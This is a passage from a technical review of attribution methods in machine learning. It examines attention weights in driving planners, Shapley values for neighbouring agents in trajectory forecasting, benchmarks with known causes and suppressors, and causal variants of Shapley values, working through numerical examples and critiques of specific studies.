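Lusvarghi and colleagues also consider a car that stops at a junction to let the self-driving car pass. Annotators of an earlier dataset had labelled such a car as relevant, but adding it to the road did not change the self-driving car's planned path. The researchers take this as a weakness of human labels. However, they had given the planning software the other car's true future path, including the stop. A human driver wouldn't have this information and might reasonably slow down.

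### Attention against measured effects

Many driving models are transformers, networks that use attention weights to control how much information flows from one input to another. People often read these weights as attributions. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested this interpretation on PlanT 2.0, which plans a car's speed and path, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed each nearby object in turn and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres. Smaller changes could result from listing the same objects in a different order.

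On straight roads with one lane in each direction, the attention weights picked out the relevant object 98% of the time when there was one. When two objects were relevant, which happened only on larger roads and at junctions, the weights identified fewer than half of them. Even with the strictest threshold, only 19 to 52% of the selected objects were relevant, depending on the type of road and the number selected.

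PlanT learned by imitating a driving program that adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest this may be why PlanT usually attends to the vehicle ahead, whether or not that vehicle limits the car's speed. In one scene, the attention weights were higher for a vehicle leaving the junction than for one crossing the car's path.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be real causes, though, because this study removes objects one at a time. That method would count both approaching cars in the left-turn example as irrelevant. The study also measures effects only on PlanT's output, so we can't infer from them whether an object would have influenced a human driver.

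### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues compared Shapley values with the human labels directly. They computed a Shapley value for each neighbour, using the negative log-likelihood as the loss. They call a neighbour a "super agent" if including it lowers this loss on average over coalitions, and a "confounding agent" if including it raises the loss.

In an insertion test, they added neighbours to each scene from most to least helpful. The error fell at first, then rose as they added the harmful ones. The next table shows the average distance error in metres with no neighbours, with only the helpful ones, and with all of them. The last column shows the share of the helpful neighbours' improvement that disappears when the harmful ones are added.

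| Model | No neighbours | All neighbours | Helpful only | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.116 | 1.053 | 0.961 | 59% |
| LAformer | 1.024 | 0.948 | 0.882 | 46% |
| BeTop | 1.221 | 0.988 | 0.912 | 25% |
| EDA | 0.841 | 0.673 | 0.667 | 3% |
| MTR | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 3% |

QEANet and LAformer use the nuScenes driving data, and the others use the Waymo data. Jost and colleagues say that the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. This is broadly fair for QEANet, though slightly overstated. It does not describe EDA or MTR, which gained a lot from neighbours and lost almost nothing to harmful ones.

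They present cancellation as an alternative to Makansi and colleagues' conclusion that forecasting models ignored neighbours. Cancellation can explain why removing all neighbours at once makes little difference, but not why the earlier scores were near zero. Those scores used only the most helpful neighbour in each scene, so harmful neighbours could not offset it. The simpler explanation is that the two studies examined different models, and the newer ones use neighbours more.

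### Choosing neighbours with hindsight

Jost and colleagues acknowledge that they need the true path to decide which neighbours were helpful. Some of the advantage of the "helpful only" forecasts therefore comes from how the neighbours were selected, and even a perfect model would show the same pattern.

Suppose a car turns left or right equally often, and a neighbour's movements indicate the correct direction in 80% of scenes. A perfect model gives the indicated direction a probability of 80%. The table shows the resulting logarithmic penalties, using natural logarithms:

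| Information used | Penalty when the neighbour is right (80%) | Penalty when it is wrong (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neighbour in every scene | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Neighbour only where it helped | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

In a fifth of the scenes, the neighbour counts as harmful even though the model used its information perfectly. Dropping it from those scenes appears to improve the forecast from 0.50 to 0.32, but nobody could pick out those scenes in advance. About half of the neighbour's apparent benefit is "lost" here, close to the results for QEANet and LAformer. A neighbour that counts as harmful in a single scene is therefore not evidence of a fault in the model.

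Jost and colleagues did find one sign of a fault in QEANet. Harmful neighbours had a much stronger effect in new scenes than in the scenes it was trained on, which suggests that the model had partly memorised irrelevant details. A random agent like the one Makansi and colleagues used would help to show how much of the remaining pattern comes from hindsight, because it would also look helpful in some scenes and harmful in others by chance.

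"Confounding agents" need not be confounders, because a neighbour gets this label if it makes a single forecast worse. Such a neighbour may be a real cause. For example, drivers usually brake for a pedestrian, so including the pedestrian can worsen the forecast for a driver who did not brake. Real confounding can also make a neighbour improve the forecast. If a red light stops both the target and a car in the next lane, the other car's braking helps predict the target's, although neither car influences the other.

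### Agreement between models and with the labels

Jost and colleagues also checked whether the same neighbours were helpful each time. When they ran one trained QEANet model five times with different random seeds, the results were mostly the same. But when they trained the model five times with different seeds, the five versions agreed about as often as chance would predict. If each version labelled neighbours helpful or harmful at random, with equal odds, all five would agree on one neighbour in 16.

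An engineer who uses a model's attributions to learn which road users matter could therefore reach different conclusions after retraining the model on the same data. But this check uses only the sign of each attribution, not its size. A distant parked car may get a tiny attribution whose sign varies between versions, even if the attribution for the car directly ahead has the same sign in all of them. Comparing only the large attributions would show whether the disagreement matters.

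Jost and colleagues compared attributions for MTR with human labels by Roelofs and colleagues. Causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful in all five versions of the model, and many were harmful. Non-causal agents followed the chance pattern. Jost and colleagues conclude that the model does not prioritise causally relevant agents.

Their own deletion test points the other way. The table shows the average absolute change in error per scene.

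| Model | Causal agents deleted | Non-causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% |

Causal agents are a small minority in most scenes, yet deleting them changed MTR's error about five times as much as deleting all the others, so the model responds more to the labelled causes. The two results are compatible because the deletion test measures how strongly the forecast responds to a group of agents, while the sign of a Shapley value shows whether the response to one agent brought the forecast closer to the path the car happened to take. In the example of the left and right turns, a perfect model relies heavily on a neighbour that is harmful in a fifth of scenes.

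So the sign of an attribution doesn't reliably identify the causes that people have labelled, but the model may still treat causes and non-causes differently. The natural next test is to rank the agents in each scene by the absolute size of their attributions and check whether the labelled causes come first.

Even a good model would not match the labels perfectly. A car stopping at the same red light as the target does not cause the target's behaviour, but a forecaster has good reason to use it. The deletion test has another problem. Leaving the cyclist out of a coalition is supposed to show what the model would predict without knowing about the cyclist, but the resulting input describes a road with no cyclist on it. Leaving out agents at random during training might reduce this problem. When Roelofs and colleagues did this with stationary agents, one version of MultiPath++ became more accurate,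 and its average response to deleting non-causal agents fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres.

### Making models less sensitive

Jost and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of irrelevant neighbours with an information bottleneck. This is an extra part of the network that compresses what the model knows about the neighbours before it makes a forecast. Training then minimises

−I(Y; T | X) + β I(N; T | X)

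where Y is the target's future path, X is the target's own past, N is the information about the neighbours and T is its compressed version. I(Y; T | X) measures how much T reveals about the future path to someone who already knows the target's past. The second term penalises T for keeping information about the neighbours, and β sets the size of the penalty. Unlike the selection of helpful neighbours, the bottleneck works without the true path once training is over.

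The results were mixed. QEANet's error fell from 1.053 to 1.042, a small part of the apparent gain from using only helpful neighbours, and it fell by a similar amount when the model received no neighbours at all. MTR and EDA also improved slightly, but the distance errors of LAformer and BeTop increased. In MTR, the bottleneck did not increase agreement between training runs or make more of the labelled causes helpful.

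The bottleneck made MTR less sensitive to deletions of both non-causal and causal agents. The change in error fell from 12.7% to 11.6% for non-causal agents and from 61.7% to 58.1% for causal ones. Jost and colleagues accept that the method does not teach a model to tell causes from non-causes.

Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) approached that task more directly in *Curb Your Attention*. Their model, CRiTIC, uses a separate network to estimate which agents influence which others, and suppresses information from the rest. The network learns this without human labels, because training limits the number of links between agents. On a measure that combines precision and recall, its choices scored 0.37 against the human labels, where 1 is perfect. Random choices would score roughly the share of causal agents, or about 0.13, so the network matched the labels better than chance but was far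 from reproducing them.

Deleting non-causal agents changed CRiTIC's error by 9 to 16%, depending on how many links between agents it could use, compared with about 20% for the version of MTR that Ahmadi and colleagues trained. They warn against judging a model by this number alone, because a model with no such links would be perfectly robust to these deletions but could not respond to a car braking ahead.

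## How do attribution methods perform on data whose causes are known?

When an attribution disagrees with a human label, either could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the data with a program that computes every outcome from written equations. They can then work out which features affect the outcome, although this is easy to get wrong. They can also set any feature to a new value and run the program again, or deliberately hide a common cause. Such a test can prove that a method fails under a particular causal structure, but it can't show how often that structure occurs in hospital records or sales data.

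### Ten simulated mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues tested their framework for kinds of irrelevance on ten simulated mechanisms. Each has 18 features, of which six have a role specific to the mechanism and twelve are pure noise. For each mechanism, they generated seven datasets of 50 cases, seven of 500 and seven of 5,000. They then calculated the share of each method's total absolute importance assigned to features that are irrelevant in a given sense. A lower share is better.

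Raskutti and colleagues used the true function instead of a fitted model wherever a method allowed it, to keep errors from model fitting out of the comparison. This gives integrated gradients a large advantage, because any input missing from the true equation gets an attribution of exactly zero. SAGE, MinShap and leave-one-out compare the errors of models with different sets of features, so for these methods the researchers had to train ensembles of decision trees to learn the function from the data.

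In the mechanism with correlated proxies, three features cause the outcome, and each of the other three equals one of the causes plus noise. Suppose a cause has variance 1 and a coefficient of 3, and the noise in its proxy has a standard deviation of 0.3. The cause explains 9 units of the outcome's variance by itself, but adds only 0.74 once the proxy is known. The loss-based Shapley values are 4.87 for the cause and 4.13 for the proxy, so a method like SAGE gives almost half the credit to a feature with no effect on the outcome. Leave-one-out scores the proxy at 0 and the cause at only 0.74.

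MinShap gave zero to all the features in this mechanism, including the real causes. MinShap's true value for a cause is small, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to fall below the true value. Knockoffs did better, giving the proxies almost no importance and distinguishing them from the causes more clearly as the datasets grew. Integrated gradients also gave the proxies zero, but only because the method was applied to the true equation, which leaves them out, whereas a trained network might have used them.

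With hidden confounding, every method fails as a guide to causes. The six features are noisy readings of six hidden variables, and only the hidden variables influence the outcome. The function that integrated gradients explain here is three times the sum of the visible features, so each feature gets credit, although setting any of them would not change the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues report no causal score for this mechanism. They call all the features relevant in the caption of their results figure, but their own classification correctly lists them all as causally irrelevant. Under that classification, any method that gives credit at all gives 100% of it to irrelevant features, so this share can't distinguish between methods.

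The mediated chains are two sequences of three features in which only the last feature influences the outcome directly. SAGE did worse than every other method here because it credited the earlier features, which add nothing once the last one is known. MinShap gave them no credit. Integrated gradients also give them none, because the equation contains only the last feature of each chain. Knockoffs and leave-one-out measure what a feature adds to all the others, so with enough data they should also leave out the earlier features.

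But the earlier features are real causes. If someone reads the scores as causal claims, SAGE's scores for these features are right and the other methods' zeros are wrong. As with the chain discussed before, though, SAGE would give these features the same scores if the causal arrows were reversed and the features had no effect.

In one mechanism the outcome depends on the product of two features, and in another on the product of their signs, so the features matter only in pairs. MinShap gave every feature zero because none helps without its partner. Leave-one-out keeps the partner, so in principle it can detect the interaction, but the decision trees did not learn the interaction well enough. SAGE relies on the same kind of model and has the same limitation. Knockoffs performed much like the lasso, which does poorly on nonlinear data, but gave less credit to irrelevant features. Integrated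 gradients identified the right features, again using the true equation.

Partial dependence also did well on the interactions, even though each feature's true curve is flat in these cases. This is probably because the other feature in the interaction rarely averages exactly zero in a finite sample, which gives the curve a slight slope. The curve for an unused input is perfectly flat, so the interacting features get all of the total score, tiny as it is. A fitted model would usually give the unused inputs small scores too, so the apparent success could disappear.

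### Mistakes in the answer key

In the mechanism with redundant pairs, each pair consists of a feature and a slightly noisy copy of it, and the outcome is three times the sum of the pairs' averages. Raskutti and colleagues classify the copies as causally irrelevant. But raising a copy by one unit while holding the original fixed increases the average outcome by 1.5, so by their own definition the copy is a cause, exactly as strong as the original.

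Integrated gradients therefore correctly give about half of their total credit to the copies, although Raskutti and colleagues count this half as a causal error. Leave-one-out is the method that fails. It scored the paired features no higher than pure noise, because the models performed almost as well when one member of a pair was missing. MinShap has the same problem, since its score can't exceed the leave-one-out score. SAGE should divide the credit about equally, which is correct here. Knockoffs gave the copies some importance, but less than integrated gradients did.

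The copies do not quite fit the paper's other labels either. A copy adds a little information even when the original is known, because the copy's noise is part of the equation for the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues say it adds none. That would be true of a perfect copy, but then the original would also add nothing once the copy is known, and there would be no reason to list only one of them.

The product-of-signs mechanism contains the opposite mistake. Raskutti and colleagues list its features as statistically irrelevant by themselves but causally relevant. Since the features are independent random draws, setting one has the same effect on the distribution as observing it, so their theorem on random assignment implies that statistical and causal irrelevance coincide. Whatever the sign of x₁, the product is +1 half the time, as in the earlier example of a treatment whose effect depends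 on a trait. Reversing the sign of x₁ would change each individual outcome, so there is a good case for calling x₁ a cause, but that requires a definition based on individuals instead of the overall distribution.

The causes are rarely known in real data. Raskutti and colleagues also applied twelve methods to a model that distinguishes two types of tumour, using 300 molecular features from 461 samples. The typical feature's strongest correlation with another feature was 0.72. MinShap gave all 300 features a score of zero, which resembles the simulation with correlated proxies. But nobody can tell which of the other eleven rankings is most accurate without knowing which molecules influence the type of tumour.

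### Recovering links between events

CAUSE, the method described earlier for finding Granger causality in sequences of events, had to work with a network trained on data. It uses integrated gradients to compare the predicted number of events of each type with the prediction for a history that keeps the times of past events but removes their types. The contributions therefore reflect the types of past events rather than their times.

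To score the link from A to B, Zhang and colleagues add up the contributions of all past A events to the predictions for B, then divide by the number of A events. If 100 prescriptions contribute a total of −20 to the expected number of relapses, the score is −0.2, which suggests that the prescriptions make relapses less likely. A blank history would not normally appear in the training data, so the network's predictions for one could be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that pushes these predictions towards zero.

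The study used three synthetic datasets. Events make later events more likely in the first and less likely in the second, while in the third, two types of event act together on another type. The study also used real data on when phrases appeared on different websites, and treated links between the sites as an approximate answer key.

Three of the comparison methods use Hawkes processes, models in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events and these effects add up. The other is a neural network that infers links from its attention weights. The scores below give the probability that a real link ranks above a non-link, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

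| Data | CAUSE | Best Hawkes method | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events encourage others | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Events discourage others | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Events act in pairs | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Phrases on websites | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The best Hawkes method came first when its assumptions matched the data, but did little better than chance when some events made others less likely. CAUSE handled all three kinds of influence, though it ranked the strength of the links less accurately. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 a perfect match, its ranking scored 0.53 on the first two datasets, 0.33 on the pairs and 0.08 on the websites.

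In the synthetic datasets, events have a clear time order and every type of event is recorded, so the data largely meet the conditions under which Granger causality indicates real causes. The good results show that attributions can find causal links under those conditions. But CAUSE also predicted events more accurately than its competitors, so the results don't show that attributions find links better than other ways of interpreting a network. The low score for the websites is harder to interpret. Two sites may repeat the same news agency without influencing each other, and a site can copy a phrase from another without linking to it, so the score could reflect errors in both the method and the answer key.

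### Credit for suppressors

Stefan Haufe's research group has built several benchmarks around suppressors, such as the breakfast in the diabetes example. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) uses images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class of an image affects its upper-left and lower-left corners. A random disturbance, unrelated to the class, affects the upper-left and upper-right corners. The upper-right corner therefore contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to subtract the disturbance from the upper-left corner.

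Researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images each, at five signal strengths, and measured how well each attribution method separated class-related pixels from the others. Even at the highest strength, where the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME scored only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Permutation importance, which measures the rise in error after shuffling a feature's values, did no better. SHAP did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through a network and divides it among the inputs. Permutation importance and LRP assigned much more importance to the upper-right corner, which is unrelated to the class, than to the lower-left corner, which contains only the class signal and ordinary noise.

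The most successful methods were based on the covariance between each pixel and the classifier's output. To see why, let x₁ = y + r and x₂ = r, where y is the outcome and r is an independent disturbance. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers y perfectly by using x₂, called a suppressor, to cancel r. This gives x₂ a coefficient of −1, but its covariance with the model's output is zero because r is independent of y. The covariance of x₁ with the output is the variance of y. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a similar two-feature problem to show that several popular methods can't assign the suppressor zero importance when the features are correlated.

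Wilming and colleagues count credit for a suppressor as an error because they require an important feature to be statistically related to the outcome. This requirement tests whether an attribution is correct about the data. The coefficient of −1 is still correct about the model, since changing x₂ changes the output. A feature can also meet this requirement without being a cause, because proxies and effects of the outcome are related to it too.

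*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the benchmark to nonlinear problems. Classifiers had to distinguish arrangements of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in images of 64 by 64 pixels. The study covered four tasks, three kinds of background, three types of model and 16 attribution methods. Smoothing the background made neighbouring pixels correlated, which turned some of them into suppressors and usually made the attributions worse. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector that does not use the model beat nearly all the attribution methods on two of the tasks, including one where the shapes could appear anywhere in the image.

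The other task involves an interaction. Both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Each shape is bright in half the images of either class, so no single pixel is related to the class, though the pixels clearly matter in combination. Clark and colleagues count the pixels of both shapes as important, which contradicts the earlier requirement of a statistical relationship, although they say the two agree. The requirement rightly excludes suppressors, but it would also exclude these pixels and the two coin flips discussed earlier.

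In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, the group (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transforming the pixels before training, so that they were no longer correlated, would improve the attributions. On average, three of the five transformations brought the attributions close to the quality achieved with uncorrelated backgrounds. The improvement varied a lot between attribution methods and types of model.

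The transformation mixes the suppressor with the other feature instead of removing it. In the two-feature example, if y and r have variance 1, a standard version replaces x₂ with (3x₂ − x₁)/√5, which equals (2r − y)/√5. The best model still uses this new feature, with half the weight of the other one. The new feature is also related to the outcome, because it contains part of x₁. Anyone who applies its attribution to the original x₂ would still be wrong.

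### A watermark on cats and dogs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in those pictures than in pictures of cars, so the classifier seemed to be using it as a shortcut. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this interpretation with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the pictures. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

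The networks in the first group used the watermark. They scored 0.92 (0.5 is chance) on new pictures where the watermark followed the same pattern as in training, but only 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained with a balanced watermark scored 0.89 on both sets of pictures. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, they should differ clearly between the two groups.

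The attributions hardly differed between networks trained with an informative watermark and those trained with a balanced one. In both cases, adding the watermark to a picture raised the average importance of the pixels in that area from about the same as the rest of the picture to about twice as much. Across five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this measure, while the type of watermark used in training explained only 2 to 3%.

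This is partly because the methods respond to bright pixels. The researchers also stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks were just as accurate, but adding the watermark now lowered the importance that three of the five methods assigned to that area. One of the three was integrated gradients, though the drop was visible only for networks trained on data that included watermarks. Integrated gradients multiplies slopes by each pixel's distance from a baseline, so if the baseline is zero, changing how brightness is stored changes which pixels are far from it.

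Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions are largely independent of the model. They slightly overstate the result for the networks trained without watermarks. Those networks' score fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on pictures where the watermark was more common on dogs, so the watermark did affect their output, and attributing some of the output to it is correct. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which hides whether the watermark's pixels push the output in the same direction or cancel out. To test more fairly how well the methods describe the model, they could compare the signed attributions with the change in output when the watermark is added. The comparison between the informative and balanced watermarks is still strong evidence against using highlighted pixels to diagnose shortcuts.

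### Comparisons with physical experiments

The comparison of Enformer with enhancer experiments, described earlier, uses experimental results as the ground truth instead of artificial data. Shuffling an enhancer's sequence gives a form of leave-one-out importance, in the same units as the measured effect of silencing the enhancer. Because the units match, the comparison could show that Enformer's values were far too small, which a ranking alone could not.

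Biologists can also reduce the activity of one gene at a time and record how thousands of others respond. Raskutti and colleagues warn that such data can make a model look better than it is, because the procedure itself changes a cell, whichever gene the biologist targets. Suppose every intervention raises the activity of a stress gene by 10%. A model that always predicts a 10% rise will do much better than one that predicts no change, but it has learned nothing about what any particular targeted gene does. A model should therefore be compared with the best single prediction for all interventions.

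These experiments measure a gene's total effect. To isolate the direct effect, Raskutti and colleagues compare treated and untreated cells in which all the other genes are equally active. They say that this removes confounding, but the comparison can also create bias if something unmeasured influences both an intermediate gene and the response, as with the satisfaction survey in the discount experiment.

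The following table compares the main tests of attributions.

| Test | Reading it checks | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or restoring the top-ranked inputs | These inputs change the model's output | The ranking finds inputs that move the output | Whether the attributions have the right size, and how the model treats familiar inputs |
| Scrambling the model's weights | The attribution reflects what the model learned | Training affects the attribution | Whether the credited inputs are the right ones |
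| Null control | A clear attribution is more than noise | The method gives no credit to an input without a role | Whether it detects real influences |
| Positive control | A near-zero attribution means little use of the input | The model can use such an input, and the method detects it | Whether other data contain an influence to detect |
| Human labels | The attribution picks out causes | The method agrees with people's judgement | Indirect causes and labelling mistakes |
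| Suppressor benchmark | A credited feature is related to the outcome by itself | The method gives suppressors little credit | Whether the feature is a cause, a proxy or an effect |
| Recovery of Granger links | One type of event helps to predict another | The method finds the links when the data include every relevant event type | Hidden common causes |
| Simulation with known equations | The feature causes the outcome | The reading is correct for that mechanism | Whether real data have the same structure |
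| Physical experiment | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention | The prediction is correct for the interventions tested | Other interventions and populations |

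## Can causal knowledge be built into attributions?

Someone who knows the causal graph can use it to check an attribution afterwards, as in the simulations above. Several methods instead use all or part of the graph to calculate the attribution. They change either the orders in which inputs can join a coalition in the Shapley calculation or the value function.

### Three ways to divide one prediction

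Suppose X₁ influences X₂, as the season influences the temperature. A model uses only X₂ and outputs f = 2x₂. Both features have a mean of 0, and the average of X₂ for a given x₁ is 0.5x₁. For an input with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6, compared with an average output of 0.

A coalition with X₂ in it always has the value 6, because X₂ alone fixes the output. The attributions therefore depend on the value of X₁ alone and on which feature joins first:

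- The marginal value function ignores x₁ when it draws X₂, so X₁ alone has a value of 0. The Shapley values are 0 for X₁ and 6 for X₂.
- A causal value function sets X₁ to 2 and lets X₂ respond. The average of X₂ becomes 1, so X₁ alone has a value of 2. X₁ adds 2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, which gives Shapley values of 1 and 5.
- An asymmetric calculation lets X₁ join first every time, because it is the cause. The values are then 2 and 4.

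These results measure different quantities in the same model. The 0 is the direct effect of X₁ on the output. The 2 is its total effect, which is entirely indirect. If someone set the real X₁ to 2 and X₂ responded, the average output would rise by 2. The causal Shapley value of 1 is halfway between the two effects, and no single intervention would produce it. For X₂, 6 is the effect of setting it to 3, and 4 is what remains after subtracting the part already expected from x₁.

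The same data could come from a world where X₂ influences X₁, or where a hidden common cause influences both. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, derive formulas for all three worlds, and Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, sets out which method gives which result. For the numbers above, the values of X₁ and X₂ are:

| Value function and orders | X₁ → X₂ | X₂ → X₁ | Hidden common cause |
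|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, all orders | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| Conditional, all orders | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| Conditional, causes first | 2 and 4 | 0 and 6 | 1 and 5 |
| Causal, all orders | 1 and 5 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| Causal, causes first | 2 and 4 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |

In the last two worlds, setting X₁ would not change X₂ or the output. When a hidden cause links the features, the conditional value function still gives X₁ credit, even with a rule that causes be added before their effects. Neither feature causes the other, so the rule does not set their order.

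### Putting causes first

In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (third row of the table), Frye, Rowat and Feige keep three of the four Shapley conditions and drop the one that requires equal values for inputs that add the same amounts. This lets them average over only those orders in which known causes join before their effects. The analyst doesn't need a full causal graph. Knowing that age comes before education, for example, is enough to rule out some orders, and the rest keep equal weight.

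In their main example, a neural network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. It is 85% accurate, compared with 76% for always predicting the lower income. The asymmetric calculation adds age, sex, race and native country first, then features such as marital status, occupation and working hours. Sex has a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equal to about 3% of the accuracy, because it helps to predict several of the later features.

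This supports the claim that sex helps predict income before the later features are known. It supports a claim about the effect of sex on the model's output only if sex shares no hidden causes with those features, which the order alone doesn't establish.

Frye and colleagues also reverse the order to test for discrimination. A university might consider it acceptable that gender influences which department people apply to, and that departments differ in how many applicants they admit. Department then joins before gender, so gender gets credit only for what it adds once department is known. But the calculation conditions on the observed department instead of setting it, so collider bias can return. If gender and grades both influence the choice of department, gender carries information about grades among applicants to the same department. Gender can then get credit when it joins before grades,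 even if the model uses only department and grades. Requiring grades to join before gender as well avoids this.

Asymmetric values can also change a lot when the analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength. Heskes and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ. For an output of 1, each flip has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst draws a zero-strength arrow from the first flip to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, although neither the data nor the model has changed.

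### Letting the real features respond

Heskes and colleagues leave the orders alone and change the value function to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues use the same expression for changing the numbers entered into the model. Heskes and colleagues instead intervene on the real features, so the effects of those features change too. Their result describes how the model's output would change if someone changed the real season and the weather changed as a result.

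The calculation splits each contribution into a direct part, which comes from entering the feature's value into the model, and an indirect part, which comes from the changes the feature causes in other features. Marginal values have only the direct part. In the chain, X₁'s contribution of 1 is entirely indirect, and X₂'s contribution of 5 is entirely direct.

A full causal graph is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues accept a partial order of groups of features. For each group, the analyst has to say whether the features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. Setting one feature changes the others in its group only if they influence one another. The researchers estimate the distribution of the features from the data, assuming it is normal.

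"Causal Shapley Values" (Heskes et al., 2020) applies the method to bike rentals in Washington, D.C., placing the long-term trend first in the causal order, then the season, then the weather. The model predicts 6,117 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13 degrees Celsius. The marginal Shapley values attribute both predictions mostly to temperature. The causal values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, so they reflect that 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Both kinds of values explain the model's predictions, so if the model is wrong about how temperature affects rentals, the causal values will contain the same error.

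### From the model's output to the outcome

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the model's output with the real outcome. In their do-Shapley values, a coalition's value is

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

In the subscription simulation, ad spend has no effect on renewal, so its do-Shapley value is zero. Its causal Shapley value may still be nonzero because the trained model uses ad spend.

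Causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values can also differ when a feature is a real cause of the outcome. Suppose that, in the chain, an extra unit of X₂ raises the outcome by 1, but a hidden common cause of X₂ and the outcome has led the model to learn a coefficient of 2. The causal Shapley values are still 1 and 5, but the do-Shapley values are 0.5 and 2.5. Someone who read the causal Shapley values as effects on the outcome would expect twice the true effect.

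Without an experiment, do-Shapley values require every coalition's effect to be identifiable, meaning that the graph and the distribution of the observed data determine it. Jung and colleagues prove that this holds if no feature is linked by hidden common causes to a variable it directly influences. Software can check this condition without going through every coalition. The example with the coefficient of 2 fails it because X₂ and the outcome share a hidden cause. An analyst could still recover the true coefficient by assuming that effects are linear and using X₁ as an instrument, but the graph alone doesn't justify that assumption.

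The paper's motivating example is a streaming company with the same causal graph as the subscription simulation. Product need is a recorded feature in the example but not in the simulation, so the condition fails for the simulation's discount, whose attribution had the wrong sign.

Identifiable effects still have to be estimated. One of the paper's estimators gives more weight to cases with feature values that were unlikely in their circumstances, and another predicts the outcome by regression. A third combines both and converges to the right answer if either part is correct. In simulations with three causal graphs, the third estimator's feature rankings had correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 with the true do-Shapley rankings, while rankings by conditional values had correlations of −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. The two kinds of ranking can therefore differ widely, though conditional values were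 never meant to measure effects on the outcome.

If the features share no hidden causes with the outcome and none of them is an effect of it, a model that correctly predicts the average outcome for every combination of features also predicts the average when someone sets them all. Its causal Shapley values then equal the do-Shapley values, provided the graph of the features is right. The model has to be accurate for the combinations that interventions would create, including ones that are rare in the data.

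### Setting the other features

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context", to remove collider bias. They treat the feature being scored differently from the others, which they call its context. The method sets the context by intervention but only observes the feature itself:

contribution of Xⱼ in context S = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The usual Shapley weights then average these contributions over all contexts. Setting a collider cuts the arrows that lead into it, so its causes no longer become associated. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero attribution if no path in the graph transmits association between it and the outcome. In the breakfast and diabetes example, breakfast gets zero and the glucose reading keeps its attribution.

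But the reading doesn't cause diabetes, so a cc-Shapley value is not evidence of a cause. Martin and Haufe deliberately allow non-causal association, so confounded features and proxies can still get credit. If the method also set the scored feature, every feature in the breakfast example would get zero, because none of them influences diabetes. The value supports the narrower claim that a feature is associated with the outcome in a way that doesn't come from holding a collider fixed.

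In the chain, too, a feature can get credit without having an effect. Suppose the average outcome is 2X₂. If X₁ influences X₂, the cc-Shapley values of X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 5. If X₂ influences X₁, they are 1 and 6, even though X₁ then has no effect on the outcome. This second pair also sums to 7 instead of 6. Martin and Haufe accept that their values need not sum to the total, because treating the features equally produced the collider bias.

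Judging each feature on its own would also avoid collider bias, but it misses features that are informative only in combination. In Martin and Haufe's example, the outcome is the product of two fair coins with values 0 and 1, and they state that neither coin is informative alone. That is wrong for these values, because the average product is 1/2 when the first coin is 1 and 0 when that coin is 0. The example works if the coins have the values +1 and −1. Each coin then gets a cc-Shapley value of half the product.

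Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features. They compared one feature's regression coefficient by itself with its coefficient after observing or setting a second feature. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged. This confirms that the calculation behaves as the theorem predicts.

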